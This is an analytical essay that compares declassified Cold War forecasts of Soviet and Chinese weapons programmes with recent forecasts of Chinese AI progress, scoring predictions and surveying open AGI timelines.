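American intelligence analysts once had to predict when the Soviet Union or China would master a new weapon. The US government has since declassified many of their estimates, so we can check them against what happened. Much like today's forecasters of Chinese AI, the analysts were studying secretive governments, trying to count scarce materials from a distance, and guessing how much export controls and spying mattered. They got several dates badly wrong, some too late and others too early.

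### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made their first forecast of a Soviet atomic bomb in October 1946, when they had almost no evidence. They expected one between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). By July 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its analysts wrote in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date.

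On 24 August 1949, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the analysts gave the mid-1953 date again after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

The most probable date was almost four years too late, and the earliest possible date was ten months too late. The forecast had become less accurate after more study, as the range given in 1946 had missed by only about four months.

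Much of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The Americans controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2% uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies, and Western export controls covered equipment for producing the metal. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the reserves were too small for a large programme. They didn't know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining low-grade but usable deposits in the Urals.

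The CIA had evidence that its estimate of uranium reserves was wrong. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, at least 70 times the rate at which the United States produced it. Nobody needed that much pure calcium except to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. The engineer also supplied shipping documents that named a uranium plant near Moscow. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors. But they trusted their reserve estimate more, and concluded that the Soviets couldn't fuel such reactors and that the programme was going badly.

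The analysts also used the American bomb project to estimate when the Soviets could first test a bomb. They assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. This was the most accurate date they ever gave, but a year later they had replaced it with mid-1950.

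The Soviets could build a bomb faster than the American timetable suggested because the Americans had gone first. Steury lists several Soviet advantages: spies inside the American project, an official American history published in 1945, German scientists, and the certainty that a bomb could work. In 1950 the CIA still believed that the spying had not helped the Soviets. Its analytical office had also given the Soviet bomb little attention. None of the about 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was mainly about the subject.

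Predicting China's AI progress from a count of its chips relies on similar reasoning. The Soviet case is a warning that such predictions can get the timing wrong. Analysts were right that the United States was ahead, but they misjudged how far behind the Soviet Union was. It tested its bomb four years after the United States did.

### The Chinese atomic bomb

China's first nuclear test surprised the CIA less, partly because satellites and spy planes could by then photograph the sites. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) presents declassified records that show how the forecast changed. According to a draft estimate from December 1962, China might test a bomb as early as 1963 but would more likely take some years longer. The Air Force disagreed and predicted a test in 1963 or 1964.

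In 1963, photographs revealed a small reactor at Baotou, in northern China, that could make plutonium. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), analysts worked forward from that reactor:

1. It could not have started before early 1962.
2. Its fuel would need a year inside the reactor.
3. Cooling the fuel, separating the plutonium and building a device would take another nine to twelve months.

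The analysts therefore judged that China could test a bomb in early 1964 at the soonest, and that late 1964 or 1965 was more realistic if it ran into the usual difficulties. They also knew of a plant at Lanzhou for enriching uranium, the other possible bomb material. They calculated that weapon-grade enrichment would need at least twice the floor area of the plant's main building, so they expected no weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and probably none until 1968 or 1969.

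In August 1964, new photographs gave US intelligence analysts conflicting evidence about when China could test a nuclear bomb. A site at Lop Nor, in the western desert, had a 325-foot tower surrounded by bunkers and instrument positions, and the site looked as if it would be ready for a test in about two months. But the latest evidence from Baotou suggested that the reactor there had started later than the analysts had thought, so China would have no plutonium for a bomb until mid-1965.

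The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) admitted that preparing a test site without a bomb to test would be "incongruous". It explained this by noting that other Chinese programmes had progressed unevenly and that such a remote site might take a long time to prepare. On balance, it forecast no test before the end of the year, although analysts had photographs of only about half of the places where the geography would suit another reactor.

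Others were more willing to believe the signs. In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test a bomb at almost any time, and on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned publicly that a test might come soon. On 15 October the CIA's head of scientific intelligence withdrew the August judgement in a memorandum. The memorandum, *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), forecast that a test could happen at any time and would happen within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day.

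The bomb used enriched uranium rather than plutonium from Baotou. Burr traces the uranium to the Lanzhou plant, which had begun making weapon-grade uranium by late 1963, only months after the CIA had estimated that this was about five years away.

The July 1963 estimate gave the right date, late 1964 or 1965, but tracked the wrong bomb material, so it would count as a success only if judged by its date. In August 1964 the analysts had much better photographs but made a worse forecast, because they gave more weight to a supposed shortage of bomb material than to visible preparations for a test. As with Soviet uranium, they had assumed that the supplies they knew about were the only ones.

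### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. Within weeks, it launched the first artificial satellite. The Soviets had clearly beaten the United States to an important achievement, and many American officials expected them to turn it into military superiority.

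Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, trace the forecasts that followed. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. That August, a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets were testing less than expected. It had predicted 20 to 30 further test flights by July and counted only 15, so it decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a rush. The agencies agreed but still projected a large force in their estimate for 1959, which they approved in February 1960:

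| Date | Actual launchers | Projected by the Air Force | Projected by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main mistake was about Soviet intentions. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, analysts inferred that they would build many of them. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it was enormous, needed a lot of support equipment and ran on fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller, better missile.

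The analysts had good reason to suspect this earlier. They calculated that a large Soviet force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no sign of work on that scale. By April 1960 a team had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that the other agencies were missing the evidence, and nobody could prove it wrong because American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The Soviets shot one down that May, which ended the flights.

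The dispute then became worse. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the CIA's director expected 400, and the Air Force expected 700. Parkinson and Potter note that each service's dissent suited its short-term interests. The Air Force was still worth listening to, because although it was the most wrong about Soviet missiles, it had been closer than the CIA about the Chinese bomb.

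Satellite photographs and a well-placed spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, settled the matter. Penkovsky reported in May 1961 that Khrushchev was exaggerating a force that barely existed. The agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers in June, but cut that to 10 to 25 in September.

Analysts treated missing evidence differently in these cases. Most assumed that China had no second source of bomb material because they had found none, whereas the Air Force assumed that the Soviets were hiding missile bases when searches found none. How much a failed search tells us depends on how visible the thing would be. Half a million builders are hard to hide, but an enrichment plant can start production inside a building that analysts have already photographed. A secret AI project that took most of China's chips would be more like the missile bases. A much better algorithm would be easier to hide than either.

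### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The fourth case was about AI. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

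Some Americans were alarmed. A 1984 article in Creative Computing warned that Japan planned to be well on its way to a leading role in world trade by the start of the 1990s. The technology would supposedly turn a small advantage into a decisive one, and the United States had no similar plan.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project never produced the predicted lead. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that it was "fizzling to a close". The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that people were criticising it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

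One reason is that the project needed too many things to go right. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, a sympathetic assessment from the project's end, says that its goals required breakthroughs in many areas. If a plan needs five independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of happening within ten years, the chance that all five happen in that time is only about 3%.

It is less clear whether the project itself failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that its main purpose was basic research that would benefit other countries too. If they are right, the alarmed Americans mistook a research programme for an attempt to take over an industry. Either way, the Americans treated a government's plan as evidence of what its engineers would achieve.

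The warnings about Japan are harder to score than the other cases. They mostly predicted a "preeminent role" or a "decisive" advantage, without the dates and numbers that the Cold War analysts gave, so nobody can say how many years off they were.

### How large the errors were

The missile forecasts look much worse than the others if we compare numbers of launchers. For mid-1961, the middle of the range was 170 and the true number was four, so the estimate was about 40 times too high. But the agencies had expected 35 launchers in mid-1960, and the Soviets had 38 two years later. By the same method, the 91 launchers that existed in mid-1963 match the level projected for about the end of 1960. The forecast was therefore two to two and a half years early. Converting the errors to time makes the cases comparable:

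| What the analysts predicted | Date of forecast | Expected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | Almost 4 years too late |
| Chinese weapon-grade uranium | July 1963 | 1968–69 | By late 1963 | About 5 years too late |
| First Chinese test | July 1963 | Late 1964 or 1965 | October 1964 | None |
| First Chinese test | August 1964 | After 1964 | October 1964 | At least 2½ months too late |
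| About 35 Soviet ICBM launchers | February 1960 | Mid-1960 | About mid-1962 | 2 years too early |
| About 90 Soviet ICBM launchers | February 1960 | About the end of 1960 | Mid-1963 | 2½ years too early |

The analysts tended to predict too late a date for a rival to catch up with something the United States already had. But Americans were too ready to believe that a rival was about to pull ahead, as with Soviet missiles and Japanese computers. A plausible reason for the difference is that the late forecasts relied on shortages, which the rival found ways around, while the early ones relied on the rival's ambitions, which were vaguer or more modest than they looked. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give a forecaster some reason to doubt both a distant date for China to reach superhuman AI and an early date for it to take the lead.

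The analysts also gave ranges that were far too narrow. Between February 1960 and September 1961, the agencies' main estimates included nine forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force between mid-1960 and mid-1963. Only one was right, and the other eight were too high. Those eight shared the same false assumption, that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely, so as evidence of how often forecasters fail, they are closer to one mistake than eight.

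The range of 350 to 450 launchers for mid-1963 allowed for uncertainty about how fast the Soviets would build, but not for the possibility that they had decided not to build many. Forecasts of Chinese AI can fail in the same way. The lag formula, for example, gives somewhat different answers for different rates of progress, but the formula itself may be wrong, so the forecast range has to be wider than the one it produces.

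### Why famous cases mislead

All four cases are well known because something dramatic happened or because people loudly predicted that it would. Ordinary successes get much less attention, and few people who have heard of the missile gap know about two that the agencies had. When they cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs in September 1961, the same photographs strongly supported their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. They also predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

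The CIA office that got the date of the Soviet bomb wrong was at the same time telling the government that Soviet threats were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury writes that later research has vindicated this judgement, and quotes a CIA historian who considers it the office's most important contribution. But the office's critics remembered its mistake about the bomb, and the office was closed in 1950.

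Forecasters can look much less accurate than they were if historians write more about misses than successes. Suppose analysts make 100 forecasts and get 80 right, but historians write about ten of the 20 misses and only two of the 80 successes. Readers who know only those 12 forecasts will think the analysts were right 17% of the time.

People can also choose the cases that suit them. Someone who fears a Chinese breakthrough can cite the Soviet bomb and the first satellite, while someone who doubts one can cite the missile gap and the Fifth Generation. These examples are all accurate, but they don't show whether surprise breakthroughs or false alarms are more common.

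For the same reason, we can't use these four cases to estimate how often a country suddenly takes a technological lead. A rival did so in one of them, when the Soviet Union tested its ICBM and launched a satellite in 1957. But to get a base rate, we would need a list of technologies chosen without knowledge of how they turned out, including all those where the leader stayed ahead and nobody was surprised. The rate would probably be much lower than 25%, because contests in which nothing unexpected happens rarely become famous.

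### How well bombs and missiles compare with AI

The best reason to expect smaller errors about Chinese AI is that anyone can download and run most of the leading Chinese models, whereas American analysts had no such access to Soviet missiles. The main estimates of China's current lag range from four to ten months, much less than the errors of two to five years in the Cold War forecasts. Outsiders cannot test models that a company has built but not released, so forecasts about those models are more comparable to the Cold War forecasts about bombs.

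Chips resemble uranium in some ways. The United States has tried to deny both to a rival, which has made do with inferior supplies and smuggling. Analysts are still unsure of the amounts, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips spans a wide range. But a country needs only a certain amount of uranium to test its first bomb, however much another country has, while AI developers compete to reach a frontier that keeps moving. China might therefore reach a particular level of AI despite a chip shortage, as the Soviet Union built a bomb despite a uranium shortage, but the chip shortage could still keep China from taking the lead.

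The Soviet and Chinese bomb-makers also knew that a bomb was possible because the United States had already exploded one, whereas nobody has yet shown that superhuman AI is possible. If an American company builds it first, Chinese developers will know that it can be done, and the Soviet case suggests that they could follow sooner than outsiders expect. If a Chinese company tries to get there first, it will have to solve problems that nobody has solved, as the Japanese engineers had to in 1982. But Chinese developers today have far more money and much better evidence that their methods work, so the Japanese failure is weak evidence about their chances.

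The missile gap is the closest precedent for judging what Beijing wants. American analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM but wrong about how many it intended to deploy. Chinese leaders might likewise have developers capable of pursuing superhuman AI but prefer to use their chips in factories and hospitals. Both intentions and technology can change, though. Once the Soviets had a missile they wanted to deploy, they went from four launchers to 91 in two years. A forecaster who had learned from the missile gap to ignore Soviet missiles would have missed that buildup.

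Governments also learned fairly quickly when their forecasts about a bomb were wrong. Within weeks of the Chinese test, American officials knew that the device had used uranium, though they couldn't work out where China had got it. If a company trained a superhuman AI and kept it secret, there would be no explosion to detect. Forecasters might keep predicting its arrival after it already existed, and for much longer than the CIA kept predicting the Soviet bomb after the first Soviet test.

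## How forecasts about AI, and about Chinese AI, have turned out

Cold War analysts usually predicted dates, which are easy to check, but today's forecasters often give probabilities, which are harder to score. If an event given a 24% chance happens, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Forecasters have still been making testable predictions about AI since at least 2016, very few of them about China, and enough can now be checked to show some patterns.

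### How to score a probability

In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters whether a Chinese model would enter the top three of Chatbot Arena within a year (*In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by...*, 2024). Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. By late November, the consensus forecast was 24% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*, 2024). DeepSeek's R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, so the answer was Yes.

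The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability, f, and the outcome, o, where o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

B = (f − o)².

For the RAND consensus, that is (0.24 − 1)², or about 0.58. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the consensus did worse on this question than a 50% forecast would have. One forecaster who had said 4% scored 0.92. If R1 had never appeared and the answer had been No, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.06 and 0.002. Some platforms add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles all these numbers.

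Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is p but states f. The score she should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on the probability she states, and it is smallest when f equals p. If she believes the probability is 24%, she expects a score of 0.18 if she says so and 0.22 if she says 4% to look bold.

The timing suggests that these forecasters were slow to react, although a single score can't show that they judged badly, because events with a 24% chance should happen about one time in four. The consensus fell by three or four points between the end of October and late November, the month DeepSeek released an early version of R1. The final crowd forecast was still only 30%, although the full model had come out a few days earlier. The forecasts also covered a whole year, while the event took less than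 four months.

The event was also less significant than it sounds. Arena ranks models by what users like, which isn't the same as how capable the models are. Companies can also influence the ranking. A few were able to test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

### The mathematics medal that came early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a large tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events). One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest such contest for school pupils. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030.

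AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at only 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. On four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. The experts did better but still forecast poorly. Across all the subjects in the tournament, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

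These four errors are not independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have gone wrong on all four benchmarks. The forecasters finished just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But forecasters made the same kind of mistake later, when they knew what language models could do. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, the institute's forecasters expected a score of 14%, and the actual score was 33%.

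### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in early 2026. It found that it had overestimated the pace of progress, since the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted rate.

In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to about May 2029. This calculation assumes that progress stays slow relative to the scenario, and Amodei's account of much faster progress since the summer of 2026 is a reason to doubt that. Still, AI progress in 2025 was slower than some well-informed people expected, though much faster than most of the tournament's participants expected.

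Surveys of AI researchers have mostly moved towards earlier dates. AI Impacts, a research group, asks when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat people at every task. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nobody can check these dates yet, but a forecast that moves 13 years in one year can't have been very reliable.

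The answers in the same survey also depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 when every occupation would be fully automated, their date was 2116. That is 69 years later than their date for machines that can do every task, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Respondents may have imagined that customers or laws would keep some jobs for humans. Even so, the gap is so large that a single date from such a survey deserves little trust.

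Metaculus forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. In 2020 they thought the first general AI system was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 their median forecast was about 2031. About a year later it was about 2033, and another reading in 2026 was November 2030. Some of this is a sensible response to news, but when a forecast can move by two years in a few months, anyone quoting it should say when it was read.

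AI has often passed particular tests sooner than forecasters expected, while some forecasts predicted its broader effects too early. A plausible reason is that developers can aim at an existing test more easily than at automating all of AI research, which requires many abilities at once and is limited by whichever develops slowest. If that is right, forecasters should be readier to expect a Chinese model to score highly on a test than to expect China to reach superhuman AI.

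### A frontier laboratory that was 14 months behind

The Metaculus community did well on an early question about China. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked forecasters *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The community gave an 83% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question Yes in May 2024, more than a year and a half before the deadline. Their forecast's Brier score was 0.03. The forecasters deserve a little less credit if they reached 83% only shortly before the answer became clear.

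But the question was easier than its title suggests. In May 2024, China's lag on Epoch AI's index was at its maximum of 14 months. A country could evidently have a "frontier" laboratory by Metaculus' definition and still be more than a year behind the frontier, so the Yes did not mean that China had caught up.

In mid-May 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 2% chance that a Chinese model would have the highest overall score on Arena by 30 June, according to a copy of Polymarket's *中国的人工智能模型会在6月30日之前排名第一吗?*. No Chinese model had reached first place by July, so the traders' forecast had a squared error of 0.0004. The outcome was not difficult to predict with six weeks left.

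### The State of AI predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next autumn. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) puts the full record at 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. None of the 69 predictions has a probability, so the Brier score doesn't really apply. If we treat every prediction as a claim of certainty and every partial hit as a miss, the average score is 0.52, about twice as bad as saying 50% each time. But the editors surely weren't claiming certainty, and getting half of a list of bold predictions right may be quite good, though we can't tell without probabilities.

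Six of the predictions mention China or Chinese companies. Four of those, about acquisitions, trade and defence start-ups, were misses. One of the misses, from 2018, was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip-makers would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year. This did happen, but later than predicted.

The other two predictions were about Chinese research, and the editors graded both as correct. The 2018 prediction was that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". The editors graded it leniently, counting it as correct because Chinese teams had won a competition in recognising activities on video and trained an image model in four minutes.

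The more recent prediction, from 2025, is more relevant to whether China could take the lead. Air Street Press (2025), the report's publisher, summarised it as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." In July 2026, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* set a stricter standard. A Chinese model would have to come first on a broad ranking, rather than a narrow subtask, and stay there after routine updates.

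Kimi K3 then came first on Arena's web development leaderboard, scoring 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 48-point lead means users would prefer Kimi's answer about 57% of the time. In October the State of AI Report judged the forecast correct, but acknowledged that Kimi did not lead overall and that its web development lead did not last.

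By the July standard, that should have been a miss. A lenient grader could point to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which took first place on Artificial Analysis' index of agentic ability on 6 August, according to Wallstreetcn's *Artificial Analysis榜单*. That index measures how well models use tools to solve complex problems, which is broader than web design but only part of general capability. But the demand for a lasting lead may be too strict, because no model from any country since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. The prediction succeeds under its original summary and fails under the July standard, so a forecaster who wants to learn from it has to choose which one to apply.

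### Claims by executives and officials

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in a May 2024 interview that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. Epoch's index puts the lag at 14 months then. If Schmidt had been right, Chinese companies would not have matched OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, until at least September 2026. DeepSeek's R1 passed it on several benchmarks a little over four months after its release.

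By December 2024 Schmidt had changed his mind and said that China had caught up, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Although he is well informed and had advised the American government on AI, he overestimated the American lead by ten months or more in May and underestimated it by about half a year in December.

Chinese official plans set targets, so it would be unfair to grade them strictly as forecasts. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, said that by 2025 some Chinese AI technologies and applications should be among the best in the world. China met that target, because by then Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models. But the target was broad enough that a good face-recognition system would also have met it. The plan's larger aim, for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, isn't due until 2030.

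The AI Futures Project made a riskier prediction, that the Chinese government would start pooling the country's AI chips in 2026. The pooling may have begun in secret, but with a month left in the year and the industry still scattered, the prediction looks wrong, or at least early.

### Musk, Tang and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, people on the social network X discussed when China would produce a rival to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship model. xAI founder Elon Musk thought it would "probably" be the first quarter of 2027. Zhipu (Z.ai) founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, took this to mean before the end of the year. On that reading, Tang's forecast had about five weeks left to come true as of late November.

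At the time Tang's reply looked brave. Zhipu's best model was GLM-5.2, and Fable 5 was about 17% better across a range of benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Five weeks later Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nearly closed that gap on some tests and was still far behind on others:

| Test | Kimi K3 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, web development | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
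| Artificial Analysis general index | 57 | About 60 (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase, private tests of office work | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath, hardest problems | 39% | Close to 90% (best American models) |
| ExploitBench, attacks on browser software | 32% | 76% (average of leading American models) |

The office-work result is good evidence for Tang because the questions are private. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi beat every model except Fable 5 on that test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 60 on the general index comes from Cross's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts Kimi within three points of Fable 5. The weak results are just as hard to dismiss. The ExploitBench result comes from the joint test by the British and American institutes, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*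 notes that the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It scored 55 on the then-current edition of the general index and ranked fourth of 215 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The three models above it were probably all newer than the original Fable 5. If so, a Chinese model had passed Fable 5 on that index two months before Tang's deadline.

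Then, on 27 October, the company changed the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that private test sets or hidden answers now make up 60% of it, and that it includes new tests of coding and scientific research. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new edition with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 12 points behind. On the old tests the gap had been three points, and neither country's models had changed in the meantime. (Artificial Analysis counts K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights.)

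This doesn't refute Tang. The claim was about Fable 5 as it stood in June, so it depends on how the original Fable 5 would do on the new tests. Opus 5.5 is a later model, and so is Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in November (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The November result is relevant to who is winning. Anthropic went from 58 to 65 within about a month, and a Chinese company that matches Fable 5 in December will be matching a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

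Whether Tang was right also depends on whose model Tang meant. In *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, Udinmwen (2026) took the promise to mean Zhipu's own GLM models. Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5 until at least the first quarter of 2027, so on that reading Tang will probably miss the deadline and Musk's date may turn out about right. If any Chinese model counts, Tang was partly right. Chinese models matched Fable 5 at web design within weeks and probably on the old general index by October, but no public result shows them matching it at hard mathematics or hacking.

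### Too few questions to measure a bias

These are the AI forecasts above that had a probability and a clear result:

| Forecasters | Event | Chance given | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| RAND crowd, November 2024 | Chinese model in Arena's top three | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |
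| Metaculus community | Frontier laboratory in China | 83% | Yes | 0.03 |
| Polymarket traders, May 2026 | Chinese model first on Arena | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

Only three of these forecasts are about China. Averaging their scores would be pointless because the result would depend mostly on which questions people happened to write.

The table is not good evidence that forecasters underestimate both AI and China, even though most of the answers were Yes. A question can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. The RAND question ended after less than four months of a possible 12, and the Metaculus question after 12 months of a possible 31. Until all the deadlines in a set of questions have passed, Yes answers will be overrepresented among the questions that have resolved.

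The Chinese results also come from very few models. DeepSeek's R1 resolved the RAND question and fulfilled the State of AI Report's prediction that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1. Kimi K3 fulfilled another prediction and provided most of the early evidence for Tang. If DeepSeek had released R1 a year later, several of these forecasts would have looked much better or worse at the same time.

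Detecting even a large bias would take many more than the three questions that forecasters of Chinese AI have. Suppose forecasters give a 25% chance to events that happen 40% of the time. In 33 independent questions, we would expect about eight Yes answers if they were well calibrated and about 13 if they had this bias. The difference is roughly two standard deviations, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously.

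The evidence on who forecasts best is no stronger. Experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks in 2022, but nobody has run the same comparison on questions about China. Working in the industry doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Hindustan Times reported that Chinese developers doubted early in 2026 that their models would outclass American ones before 2030. It is too early to judge that forecast, but they had apparently not expected a model as good as GLM-5.2 so soon. Tang, who had a new model to promote, was much more optimistic.

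In at least one case, a straight line drawn through the results of earlier Chinese models predicted better than most people's intuitions. Kimi K3 astonished Silicon Valley, but thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. However, a straight line can't predict a sudden leap in capability, which makes this method less reliable for forecasting when China might reach superhuman AI.

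## Turning the evidence into dates and probabilities

The record of forecasts about Chinese AI is too short to show which forecasters to trust, so anyone who needs a date has to look at what each open forecast predicts and how its makers arrived at it. Most don't mention China. They give a date for the first system anywhere, and a forecaster has to work out China's date and chances from that.

### The forecasts still open

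The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

A panel of AI experts was far more cautious in April and May 2026, giving a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

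Two of the open forecasts are about China. One comes from the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, where researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The other is Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters.

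| Forecaster | Event | Date made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
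| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Metaculus | Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | October 2026 | 28 months (8 to 117) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as defined above | April–May 2026 | 2050 (2039 to 2065), if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | China has the largest AI model in 2035 | October 2025 | 25% (15% to 50%) |
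| AGI-Next speakers, in eWeek | A Chinese company overtakes the American leaders | January 2026 | Under 20% within three to five years |

The ranges for dates and months are quartiles, as Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) shows for its own question. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before each range and a quarter after it. For weakly general AI, the early quartile had already passed when Metaculus displayed it. Some forecasters may think an existing system would meet the test, and others may not have updated their answers.

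The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's probability for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, rather than 2050.

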